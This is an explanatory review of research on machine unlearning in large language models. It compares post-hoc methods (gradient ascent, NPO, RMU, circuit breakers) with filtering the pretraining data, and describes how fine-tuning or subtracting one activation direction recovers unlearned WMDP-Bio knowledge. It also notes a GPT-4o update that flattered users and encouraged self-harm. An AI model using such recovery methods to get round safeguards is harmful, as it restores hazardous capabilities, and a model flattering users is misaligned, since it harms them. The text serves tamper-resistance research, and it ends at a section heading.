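# Why unlearning after training is shallow in large language models: weight changes compared with filtering the pretraining data

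## Unlearning, data filtering and what "shallow" means

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text and pick up some unwelcome knowledge, such as private details about individuals or laboratory knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers can try to limit this in two ways. Post-hoc unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge. Data filtering removes text on the subject from the training data before or during pretraining, so that the model has little chance to learn it.

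Unlearning is much cheaper than filtering the pretraining data, but it is often easy to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of data filtering, reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently defeat existing techniques for making models resist tampering. Its filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps. Researchers often call unlearning "shallow" for this reason. The word also suggests a cause, that unlearning alters only the surface of the network, but this is a guess that needs separate evidence.

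### Weights, layers and training

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It calculates each prediction using adjustable numbers called weights, which are arranged in matrices. Each of the *Deep Ignorance* models has 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Each adjustment is one step.

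Most of the matrices belong to layers, which process the text one after another. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Inside a layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

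The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations. Unlike the weights, they change with the text the model processes.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the weights start from random values and are updated using hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Fine-tuning continues the same process from the pretrained weights, on a much smaller and more selective set of texts. Most post-hoc unlearning is a form of fine-tuning, and so is the usual attack against it. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained each model on 550 billion tokens, while their heaviest fine-tuning attack used 305 million, less than a thousandth as many.

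### The forget set, the retain set and the reference model

Machine unlearning is older than today's language models. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) traces it to privacy regulation and the need to remove particular people's records from systems already in use. As in that period, developers divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model should behave as before. The target is the model they would have got by training on the retain set alone, which is called the reference model.

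*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual formal version. Write θ for the weights of the original model, F for the forget set, R for the retain set and A for the training procedure. Unlearning should then satisfy

Unlearn(θ, F) ≈ A(R).

Retraining without the forget set is the standard because the resulting weights can't contain anything that came only from that set. The retrained model also gives a baseline for how well an unlearned model should do on questions about the forget set. It can still guess some of the contents from related text, so an unlearned model that does much worse has probably suffered damage beyond the forgetting.

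Matching the reference model's answers does not guarantee that an unlearned model has the same features. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove that two models can give identical outputs while encoding different features, and that a single training step on their final layers can then make their outputs diverge. They also construct a case in which retraining after deleting an arbitrarily small share of the data produces a feature the original model never had. Erasing alone cannot reproduce the reference model in that case, because the model must also learn the new feature. Their experiments use image classifiers, which need little enough compute to retrain for this comparison.

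Even there the cost adds up. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, needed about 155 minutes to retrain a small classifier, against 1.5 to 6.5 minutes for the unlearning methods they tested. On the larger ImageNet-1K dataset, retraining took 44 hours. For large language models the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible, and every new deletion request would mean another run. Practical methods therefore fine-tune the existing model on a two-part objective:

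loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The forget loss rewards the model for losing the target knowledge, the retain loss penalises it for changing elsewhere, and λ sets the balance.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) acknowledge in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* that a reference model is often unavailable in production. Filtered models help fill this gap for research. According to the documentation for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the baseline model of the *Deep Ignorance* suite, the filtered and unfiltered models were pretrained identically except for the data that the filters removed. A filtered model can therefore serve as an approximate reference model for anyone who tries to unlearn biology from the unfiltered one. It is only approximate because no filter separates a subject from the rest of the data perfectly.

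### Why open weights raise the stakes

Early work on unlearning hazardous knowledge focused on closed models. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes a scenario in which the provider keeps the weights on its own servers and an attacker sees only the model's outputs. In that setting, stopping the model from expressing what it knows provides much of the protection needed.

Safeguards protect much less once the developer publishes the weights for download, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains. Anyone who runs the model can switch off the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, because these are separate programs. Users can also fine-tune the weights, and they have already produced thousands of text models with the safeguards trained away. Nobody can monitor all the copies centrally or recall them.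 When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI reverted to an earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make this burdensome. Safety is therefore a matter of degree. Tamper resistance is how much modification, usually fine-tuning, a model withstands before it regains the target ability.

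### WMDP-Bio and its limits

Most of the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from one test, WMDP-Bio. It is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public benchmark that also covers cybersecurity and chemistry. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are on biology. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Publishing truly dangerous questions could spread hazardous knowledge, so specialists instead wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor to it, closely related to it or a component of it. As a check, Li and colleagues kept back 122 biosecurity questions they judged too sensitive to release. The two models they tested scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

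Capable open-weight models do well on the test. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores of 86.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b. A model with a high score may still lack a dangerous ability, because the questions test whether it knows facts, not whether it can combine them into a working plan.

The multiple-choice format also makes some answers easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They set aside 405 questions, almost a third of the total, because three other models could pick the right answer without seeing the question. They report results on the remaining 868, and on a separate version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives.

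Low scores are harder to interpret, and they matter more for unlearning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a reduced score does not demonstrate complete or robust removal. For example, *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to the WMDP-Bio questions, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time. After unlearning with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model away from its old answers, the model chose it 94.2% of the time. After Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which pushes activations on forget-set text towards a random vector, it did so 62.5% of the time. The paper treats the NPO result as effective removal, but the result is equally consistent with a model that has learned to decline.

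A low score can also come from general damage to the model. *SHRED* (2026) examined five questions from the cybersecurity part whose correct answers shared a keyword with the forget set, and found only one that the forget set could have helped a model answer. A method that lowers the score sharply may be damaging the model's knowledge of the whole field instead of removing only what it learned from the chosen texts. Five questions are a small sample, and the paper did not inspect the biology questions this way.

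### Three meanings of "shallow"

O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a passage by Jain and others from 2023. According to Jain and others, fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" around a network's capabilities but leaves them intact, and further fine-tuning revives them from few examples. Applied to unlearning, this account combines three claims that need different evidence.

Unlearning is behaviourally shallow if the lost ability returns easily. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning the model and tracking its score on that ability, without examining the network's internals.

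Unlearning is shallow in activations if the model's internal vectors still encode the knowledge after its answers have changed. Lee and colleagues measure this with a transplant. They start with the original model, which has learned a fact, and replace its activations at one layer with those of a reference model that never learned it. The probability of the correct answer falls. They repeat the transplant with activations from the unlearned model. If unlearning erased the fact at that layer, the probability falls about as far. If the fact is still there, the original model can recover it from the transplanted activations, and the probability hardly moves. The second fall divided by the first, averaged over the layers that encode the fact, gives a score from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased as thoroughly as in the reference model). One model trained to reply "I don't know" scored 0.076 on average,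 with 0.624 on yes/no questions but less than 0.05 on names and book titles. For most of these facts, the method achieved suppression, meaning the knowledge is still encoded but not expressed, and fell far short of removal.

Finally, unlearning is shallow in weights if the weights changed little, in few places or in few directions, which are three separate properties. *BLADE* (2026) keeps the number of directions low by design. It freezes the original matrices and puts the unlearning into small add-on matrices, called adapters, so switching the adapters off restores the original model. As for location, *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in the attention matrices of a one-billion-parameter model, the changes from unlearning grew towards the later layers.

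The word "deep" can mislead because researchers use it for the layers near the output, so a change confined to the deep layers is close to the surface of the model's behaviour. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses "deep unlearning" in another sense, to mean that the model can no longer work out a forgotten fact by reasoning from related ones. This mainly concerns which facts a developer should target, a question that arises however thoroughly the method erases each one.

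Unlearning can be shallow in one sense but not in another. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and retrains only the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into scores, until the model stops giving the answer. The activations before that matrix stay the same, so the unlearning is as shallow as it can be in activations. In weights, it is shallow by location because it changes only one matrix, but it need not be shallow by size. The developer could overwrite the whole matrix, and the earlier layers would still contain the fact.

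Jeon and colleagues ran this experiment on a ten-class image classifier. They froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer for 6.2 seconds to copy the original model's outputs with one class removed. Compared with five established unlearning methods, the result ranked first on a test of whether the outputs reveal which images were in the training data, and second on similarity to the reference model's outputs. It did well on both tests even though every feature below the last layer was intact.

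They then tried the reverse on methods that could change the rest of the network. They replaced each model's last layer with a fresh one, froze everything else and trained the new layer on 2% of the data. The reference model recognised the forgotten class at most 41% of the time. Three of the unlearned models recognised it more than 82% of the time, so they had kept knowledge of the class even though their unlearning methods could change the whole network.

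Shallowness in weights might explain shallowness in behaviour. Fine-tuning moves the weights in small steps, so a model that has moved only a short distance has only a short way back. Dolgova and colleagues cite earlier work by Siddiqui and others that relates relearning to how far the weights have moved from the original model. But in their own results for eight unlearning methods on image classifiers, the mismatch between a model's features and those of the reference model predicted how far the two diverged under relearning. If the same holds for language models, the surviving activations may explain the shallow behaviour, and the size of the weight change may only be a rough sign of them.

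Distances between weights are also hard to interpret on their own. Jeon and colleagues point out that the same training procedure can produce very different weights depending on the random seed. Two networks can therefore have very different weights but contain the same knowledge. A filtered model may differ from its unfiltered counterpart in every layer, and some of that difference may be unrelated to biology.

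## How post-hoc unlearning methods change a network

Most post-hoc unlearning methods share the objective described above, a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss. They differ in what the forget loss measures and in which weights may change. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and negative preference optimisation (NPO) compute the forget loss from the model's next-token probabilities, while RMU and circuit breakers compute it from activations partway through the network. All of these methods date from 2024 or earlier, but gradient ascent was still among the most widely used in 2026 according to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), as was RMU according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026).

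### Methods that act on the output

Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y, the correct continuation of the text x. Gradient ascent takes the forget set and raises that loss instead. Each step changes the weights θ according to

θ ← θ + η∇L(F),

where L(F) is the average loss on the forget set, the gradient ∇L(F) points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Training on these texts originally pushed the loss down, so pushing it back up should roughly undo their effect. In the basic version every weight in the network may move.

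The loss can rise without limit, so the method has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (*Negative Preference Optimization*, 2024) show that in a simple classifier, an example keeps changing the weights just as strongly after the classifier has forgotten it. In language models this leads to what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model loses its general abilities and produces gibberish.

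Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set R:

loss = −L(F) + λL(R).

Some retain terms compare the model's whole output distribution with the original model's instead of scoring only the correct token, but the instability remains with either kind. Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent with and without a retain term on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then must forget some of them. When the task was to forget two authors, both versions came closest to the reference model at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. Developers therefore have to stop early, and the best stopping point varies between tasks with no clear pattern.

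NPO fixes this with a brake. It adapts a technique for training on human preferences, in which the model sees a preferred answer and a rejected one. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats the forget set as a list of rejected ones. Its forget loss is the average over the forget set of

(2/β) log(1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β),

where p₀ is the probability under the original model and β is a constant. The gradient of this loss equals the gradient-ascent gradient for each example multiplied by

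w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

At the start, p equals p₀, so w is 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. With β = 1, w falls to about 0.18 once the model gives the answer a tenth of its original probability, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth. Zhang and colleagues prove for logistic regression, a much simpler model, that the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

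NPO's gradient shrinks as the answer being unlearned becomes less probable. This makes training far more stable, but the shrinkage depends only on the model's output. Once the answer is improbable, training barely changes the weights further, regardless of what the activations still encode.

### Methods that act on activations

RMU picks one layer and trains the model so that its activations there become useless on forget-set text and stay the same on everything else. Write h(x) for the activations of the model in training at that layer, and h₀(x) for those of the original model. The two losses are averages over the forget set and the retain set:

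forget loss = ‖h(x) − c·u‖²

retain loss = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

Here u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, c is a number that makes the target large, and the double bars denote a vector's length. Li and colleagues found that updating three layers was enough: the chosen one and the two before it. Users can vary this setting. For example, *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer and the set of trainable layers separately.

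In an early version of their paper, from March 2024, Li and colleagues derived the target from pairs of prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". The difference between the activations for the two prompts gave a direction meant to represent ignorance. This version cut the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by only 1.5 percentage points. The later switch to a random vector suggests that the target only needs to be something the later layers can't use, whether or not it represents ignorance.

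Circuit breakers have a different purpose. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to interrupt a model that has begun to produce a harmful answer, whatever trick the user employed to get it started. Their forget set consists of harmful answers, often without the requests that prompted them, because a model that sees the request may simply refuse and never enter the harmful state. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse harmful requests, examples of refusals. The original matrices stay frozen and only small adapters change. The losses are

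forget loss = max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x)))

retain loss = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The model therefore does well if its activations on harmful text turn at right angles to what they were, and turning them further brings no benefit. The retain loss has no weight at first and gains weight steadily, until the two losses count equally at the end.

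Zou and colleagues applied these losses at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B. Averaged over nine kinds of attack and a test without any attack, the share of harmful requests the model complied with fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and its general abilities hardly changed. None of the attacks altered the weights, so the tests didn't measure how the model would respond to fine-tuning.

### Why training tends to find a patch

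These losses measure the network's output, or its activations at one or two layers, rather than what the weights contain, so training can make any change to the weights that lowers the loss. According to the notes in EleutherAI's *unlearn*, a public collection of unlearning code, fine-tuning a few final layers may be enough to minimise losses on the output, so there is no strong reason to expect the information to disappear from the rest of the network. For example, Jeon and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an image classifier, and it passed two tests of unlearning.

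The retain loss also favours patches. A model uses many of the same features for hazardous biology as for other text, so dismantling them would change its behaviour on the retain set. It is much easier to recognise forget-set text and disrupt the processing only for that text. EleutherAI describes how a network could do this under the circuit-breaker loss. A single linear transformation at the first layer could separate forget-set text from retain-set text and shift all the forget-set activations the same way. Further training could undo the whole change by learning the inverse transformation.

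The choice of data can make such a shortcut easier to find. Li and colleagues used biology papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set, because RMU's predecessor worked better when the two had clearly different content. With closely related retain text, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to forget. But a network can easily distinguish virology papers from encyclopedia articles, and nothing in this retain set requires it to make a finer distinction. The model's scores suggest that the unlearning was too broad. The model kept most of its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its introductory virology, which the developers had wanted to preserve.

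Training also tends to stop as soon as the behaviour is gone. NPO's gradient fades, the circuit-breaker loss reaches zero once the model's new representations are at a right angle to the original ones, and developers using gradient ascent have to stop before the model collapses. EleutherAI points out that, by then, an earlier part of the network may still hold knowledge in its weights that later parts no longer extract.

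These arguments show that a patch would be easy to make, but not that real unlearned models contain one. Two studies from 2024 looked for a patch inside the network. The first examined a model unlearned with RMU, and the second examined models unlearned through their outputs.

### RMU and the disruptive direction

Arditi and Chughtai compared Zephyr-7B with a copy that Li and colleagues had unlearned using RMU. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations diverged sharply starting at the layer RMU had targeted, where the unlearned model's activations also became much larger. Arditi and Chughtai attribute this to RMU teaching the model to add a large, meaningless vector to the residual stream whenever the text looks hazardous. The later layers can't process the result, so the model outputs gibberish.

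If this is right, removing the vector should bring the model back. Arditi and Chughtai averaged the difference between the two models' activations over a set of hazardous prompts, which gave them an estimate of the disruptive direction. They scaled it to a vector d of length 1 and subtracted it from every activation h while the model was running:

h′ = h − (h·d)d.

This needs no training. The model mostly became coherent again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP-Bio and about 45% of what it had lost on the cybersecurity questions.

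Some of the lost accuracy did not return, which shows that RMU had done more than add noise. The RMU code that Arditi and Chughtai examined changes only the matrices through which MLPs write to the residual stream. They suggest that some neurons that used to contribute useful information on hazardous text may now write the disruptive vector instead, so subtracting the vector does not restore their old contribution. Their preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive, and the study was a few days' work on one model.

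*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* later repeated the test on six versions of Llama-3-8B, each unlearned with a different method. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. Removing the direction raised the RMU version's score from 28.0% to 53.9%, which closed 57% of the gap to the original, and a variant of RMU recovered 61%. General knowledge scores stayed flat, and removing random directions had no significant effect, so the gain was specific to the direction. Among the output-based methods, the NPO version recovered 64% of the gap but wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, and the gradient-difference version showed no confirmed recovery. The evidence for a single removable direction is therefore much better for RMU than for methods that act on the output.

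Even for RMU, the recovered accuracy overstates the recovered knowledge. In the replication's sample of questions that the RMU model answered correctly only after the direction was removed, just 40% of the model's explanations supported the correct answer. The share was only 63% on questions it had answered correctly all along, so part of the incoherence comes from the unlearning and not from the attempt to reverse it. The replication also reports the best results from several settings, which tends to make recovery look larger.

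The replication also tested whether these models had only learned to refuse. In the RMU variant, removing the direction associated with refusal cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but restored none of the biology knowledge, so something other than the ordinary refusal mechanism suppresses that knowledge.

Li and colleagues had reported some evidence for removal. They trained linear classifiers on the activations at each layer to pick out the correct WMDP answers, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that their method does more than hide the information superficially. But the low scores are also compatible with Arditi and Chughtai's result. *Forget What Comes Next* describes RMU as collapsing the activations for forget-set text to a single point. If the collapse is nearly complete, the differences between hazardous texts are very small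 compared with the shared vector. A linear classifier may then miss them, although the later layers can use them again once the vector is removed.

### Where output-based methods act

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied gradient difference and direct preference optimisation (DPO), the preference-training technique from which NPO derives. They started from a common view of how MLPs store facts. The first part of an MLP compares the incoming vector with a set of learned patterns and gives each pattern a coefficient according to how well it matches. The last matrix holds one value vector for each pattern. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient:

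MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ.

On this view, the value vectors contain the facts and the coefficients determine which facts the model retrieves. Unlearning could change the value vectors, the coefficients, or the attention components.

To find out which, the researchers made Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B each forget ten well-known concepts, using text from the models' own pretraining data or a replica of it. They then restored one kind of component at a time, in five neighbouring layers at once, and scored how far the model's original output recovered, from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery).

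Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring attention in the later layers raised the scores above 0.4, and restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised them to 0.8 or more. Restoring coefficients and attention together raised them above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that the unlearning left the stored facts in place and changed how the model retrieves them, mainly through the last few MLPs.

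The first half of this conclusion is stronger than the second. With the original coefficients restored, the unlearned model's own value vectors produced nearly the original answers, so they must have survived mostly intact. But coefficients are activations rather than weights, and those in the last layer depend on all the earlier layers. Copying them from the original model therefore also carries over the results of its earlier layers. A high score shows that the effects of unlearning pass through the last layers, but the weight changes that cause them could be in much earlier layers.

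Although the change in retrieval was shallow, it also extended beyond the target concepts. Hong and colleagues followed four methods, including NPO, over several rounds of training. As the models' answers about the target concepts moved away from the originals, so did their answers to unrelated questions.

### Layers that shield other layers

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a new unlearning method on these results in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*. They call layers "cover layers" if unlearning has changed them to suppress the target knowledge while the rest of the network still contains it. Cover layers would also explain why longer training does not help. The gradient for an early layer passes back through all the later layers. If those layers already block the answer, changing the early layer has little effect on the output, so its gradient is small.

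Their remedy is to retrain parts of the unlearned network inside the original model. They first unlearn the whole model with gradient difference. Then they divide it into blocks of neighbouring layers and rank the blocks by the average size of the gradient on the forget set, which they treat as a measure of how much target knowledge a block contains. They put each selected block back into the original model, freeze every other layer, and run gradient difference on the block. The training signal then reaches the block through layers that have not learned to suppress the target knowledge. Afterwards, they return the block to the unlearned model.

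Guo and colleagues tested the result by fine-tuning the model on part of the forget set and asking it about the rest. Llama-3-8B originally scored 65.6% on their selection of WMDP questions. Plain gradient difference reduced this to 30.5%, but fine-tuning brought it back to 62.4%. The block procedure reduced the score to 29.2%, and fine-tuning raised it to only 38.8%. On questions about the years of historical events, fine-tuning brought the score back to 68.3% after gradient difference and to 36.0% after the block procedure. Longer training does not explain the extra robustness, since the block procedure took 17 minutes on the historical questions and gradient difference took 20.

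This is good evidence that training blocks separately makes unlearning harder to reverse. It is weaker evidence that cover layers are the reason, because Guo and colleagues did not measure whether late layers weaken the gradient in an ordinary unlearned model. They cite Hong and colleagues for the claim that unlearning modifies only a few layers, but that study's main experiments restored activations and did not compare how much the weights changed in each layer. The results also depend on how many blocks Guo and colleagues treated. With eight blocks in total, accuracy on the historical questions after fine-tuning ranged from 30.4% to 44.9%.

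Guo and colleagues found that training only the last few layers worked poorly, although the gradients there were the largest in the network. They attributed the large gradients to those layers' role in producing the output, and excluded the last two layers from their ranking. The poor result counts against the simplest version of the patch account, in which changing a few final layers is enough. It also shows a weakness of the ranking, since a large gradient means that the output is sensitive to a layer, not necessarily that the layer stores the knowledge.

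They also used a dataset of invented people and birthdays, where the evidence for shallow unlearning is weaker. The dataset's creators report in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that their first version listed some names twice with different birthdays. After correcting this, they could no longer recover the unlearned facts, and unlearning seemed to have removed them from the weights. They warn that facts learned through fine-tuning may be a poor guide to unlearning in general. The same caution applies to TOFU, whose invented authors the model also learns about through fine-tuning.

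### Testing the retain term

If patches form because the retain loss penalises anything more thorough, switching it off should produce deeper unlearning. EleutherAI tested this with several unlearning algorithms. The researchers tuned each one until it performed well, then switched off the retain loss and repeated the unlearning. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on the forget-set material and compared its recovery, step by step, with that of a filtered model from the *Deep Ignorance* suite. Even without the retain loss, the unlearned models did not resist tampering as well as the filtered model did.

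The retain term therefore can't be the whole explanation. EleutherAI's notes on the experiment include no figures or algorithm names, so it's unclear whether removing the term helped a little or not at all. One would expect this result if the main problem lies in the forget loss. Without a retain term, an optimiser can damage the whole network, but the forget loss still doesn't require the knowledge to be removed from every layer. The easiest way to lower the loss may be to corrupt the output, and a model that produces gibberish on every subject can still have most of its knowledge in its earlier layers.

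Zhang and colleagues' results with NPO also suggest that the retain term can help with forgetting. When they raised its weight from 0 to 2 on TOFU, the unlearned model's answers about the forgotten authors became more like the reference model's. At higher weights, up to 5, the match got worse again. They suspect that the retain term helps the model keep the form of a sensible answer, while NPO removes the specific facts. Their measure compares only outputs, so it can't show whether the weights still held the facts.

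### Computing a loss at every layer

EleutherAI instead changes the forget loss so that adjusting a few layers is not enough to minimize it. One of its methods uses a tuned lens, a learned linear map with an offset that translates a layer's activations into scores for the next token, showing what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The researchers train a lens for each component of the network and compute a forget loss through every lens. The loss rewards the model either for spreading its prediction evenly over the whole vocabulary or for making the correct token unlikely. Changing only the last layers would not lower the losses at the earlier lenses.

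A lens can only detect information that a linear map can extract, so it could miss knowledge that is encoded nonlinearly but still available to later layers. A second method therefore replaces the lens with the remaining layers of the original model, which are much better at using the information in the activations. It works through the network one layer at a time, computing the forget loss by running the activations through the original layers and the retain loss by running them through the updated ones.

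Another change addresses the circuit-breaker shortcut, in which one transformation shifts all hazardous text in the same way. An additional loss pushes the activations for different forget-set texts towards right angles with one another, so that each text needs its own scrambling and no single inverse can undo them all. This could matter because Arditi and Chughtai found that subtracting one direction reversed much of the effect of RMU, which pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same vector.

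These losses all specify what the activations should not contain. EleutherAI also tries training the model to imitate an early checkpoint, a copy of itself saved partway through pretraining, that lacks the knowledge to be removed. The researchers choose the latest checkpoint that still performs near chance on the forget-set material. Because the model's internal vectors drift during training, they fit a map from the checkpoint's activations to the finished model's, then train the finished model to match the mapped activations on forget-set text. The *Deep Ignorance* models suit this method because EleutherAI published 101 checkpoints from the main stage of pretraining and 11 from the final stage.

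Applying losses at every layer rules out the simplest patches, but these losses still measure activations only on a chosen set of texts. A layer could produce harmless activations on all of those texts even if a little further training of its weights would restore the knowledge.

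## What further fine-tuning brings back

Researchers can check whether an unlearned model still holds some knowledge in its weights by fine-tuning it and testing it again. Training on the forgotten material could teach it to the model again, so they keep the answers they test out of the training text. They fine-tune the model on some of the forgotten facts, or on text about something else, and then ask about facts that the text did not contain. If the model now answers correctly, that knowledge must already have been in its weights.

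This works only if the facts are independent of one another. A model that relearns the year a war began can guess the year of its first battle, but it can't work out one person's birthday from a stranger's.

### Early experiments

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on text that was loosely related to the knowledge targeted for unlearning but did not directly answer the test questions. One model unlearned with gradient ascent gave nearly useless answers to WMDP questions, which another language model scored at an average of 1.27 on a ten-point scale. After the model was fine-tuned on general public information, its average rose to 6.2.

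A smaller experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how this can happen. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise long strings of first names in which "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, then unlearned the strings until the model never produced that pair. Next they fine-tuned it on excerpts that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". "Mark" still became more likely after "Anthony". The model produced the pair in every test if it had occurred seven times in the original text, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and in none if it had occurred once. The unlearning loss had lowered the probability of each name but left the association between them, so retraining on the first name also brought back the second. Even fine-tuning on gibberish brought the pair back in 9% of tests.

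In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that a little fine-tuning on unrelated text restored most of an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio. This happened even though the predictions they read from the model's intermediate layers before the fine-tuning were close to chance.

### Splitting independent facts in two

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned the idea into a measurement. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Write Y for the answer and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has fully removed the answer only if

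I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights would look no different if the correct answer had been 1949 instead of 1948.

To estimate this, they unlearned all the facts in a dataset, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Three of their datasets covered knowledge that Llama-3-8B had picked up in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates. Removing the near-duplicates left 785 of 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training the model on wrong answers.

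Their main result is a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

Both accuracies are for the held-out fifth. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets, when the model had lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set during unlearning. The ratio slightly overstates recovery because guessing alone scores 25%. For example, if the original model scores 70%, an unlearned model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 36%, and one with a rate of 88% has regained about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

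Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the dates. Retraining also often recovered information that had been unlearned without a retain loss. This fits EleutherAI's finding that even models unlearned without a retain loss resisted tampering less well than a model pretrained on filtered data.

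Deeb and Roger used a fourth dataset, of invented names and random birth years, to test whether the retraining itself teaches a model about the held-out facts. They retrained a model that had never seen these people on part of the list, and the highest accuracy they could get on the rest was 31.2%, not far above guessing. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar control. A model trained without the forget set continued to reveal little of it during fine-tuning on a small part of that set, whereas RMU models began to reveal it again.

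They also checked that the test can detect knowledge known to be present. They taught a model the birth years while freezing the second half of its layers, so only the first half could store them. Then they froze the first half and unlearned some of the birth years by changing the second half. The retain set was other people's birth years, so unlearning had to suppress particular people's birth years rather than birth years in general. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on part of the set quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

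A high score after retraining is therefore good evidence that the unlearning left the knowledge in place, but a low score is weaker evidence of removal, because retraining on some facts revives others only if the same mechanism hides them all. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, such as a different layer. Retraining on four fifths of the facts might then fail to revive the last fifth. The test also needs facts that nobody could infer from one another, so it doesn't suit skills such as programming.

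### Facts that a model learned by fine-tuning

The invented birthdays, which the model learned by fine-tuning, behaved differently from the other three datasets. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, roughly what a model that had lost the facts would get by guessing. After RMU, the recovery rate remained high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a relatively superficial way that is easy to reverse.

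They had only one such dataset, but *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar difference in models that process both images and text. It compared real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. The models had learned the invented items by fine-tuning, and their accuracy on these collapsed much faster during unlearning. The paper's explanation is that invented facts are relatively isolated, whereas long pretraining ties real ones to other useful knowledge.

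This supports Deeb and Roger's warning that tests on facts learned through fine-tuning are a poor guide to unlearning in general. Datasets of such facts, including TOFU, are still useful for comparing methods under controlled conditions.

### Recovery after training on school mathematics

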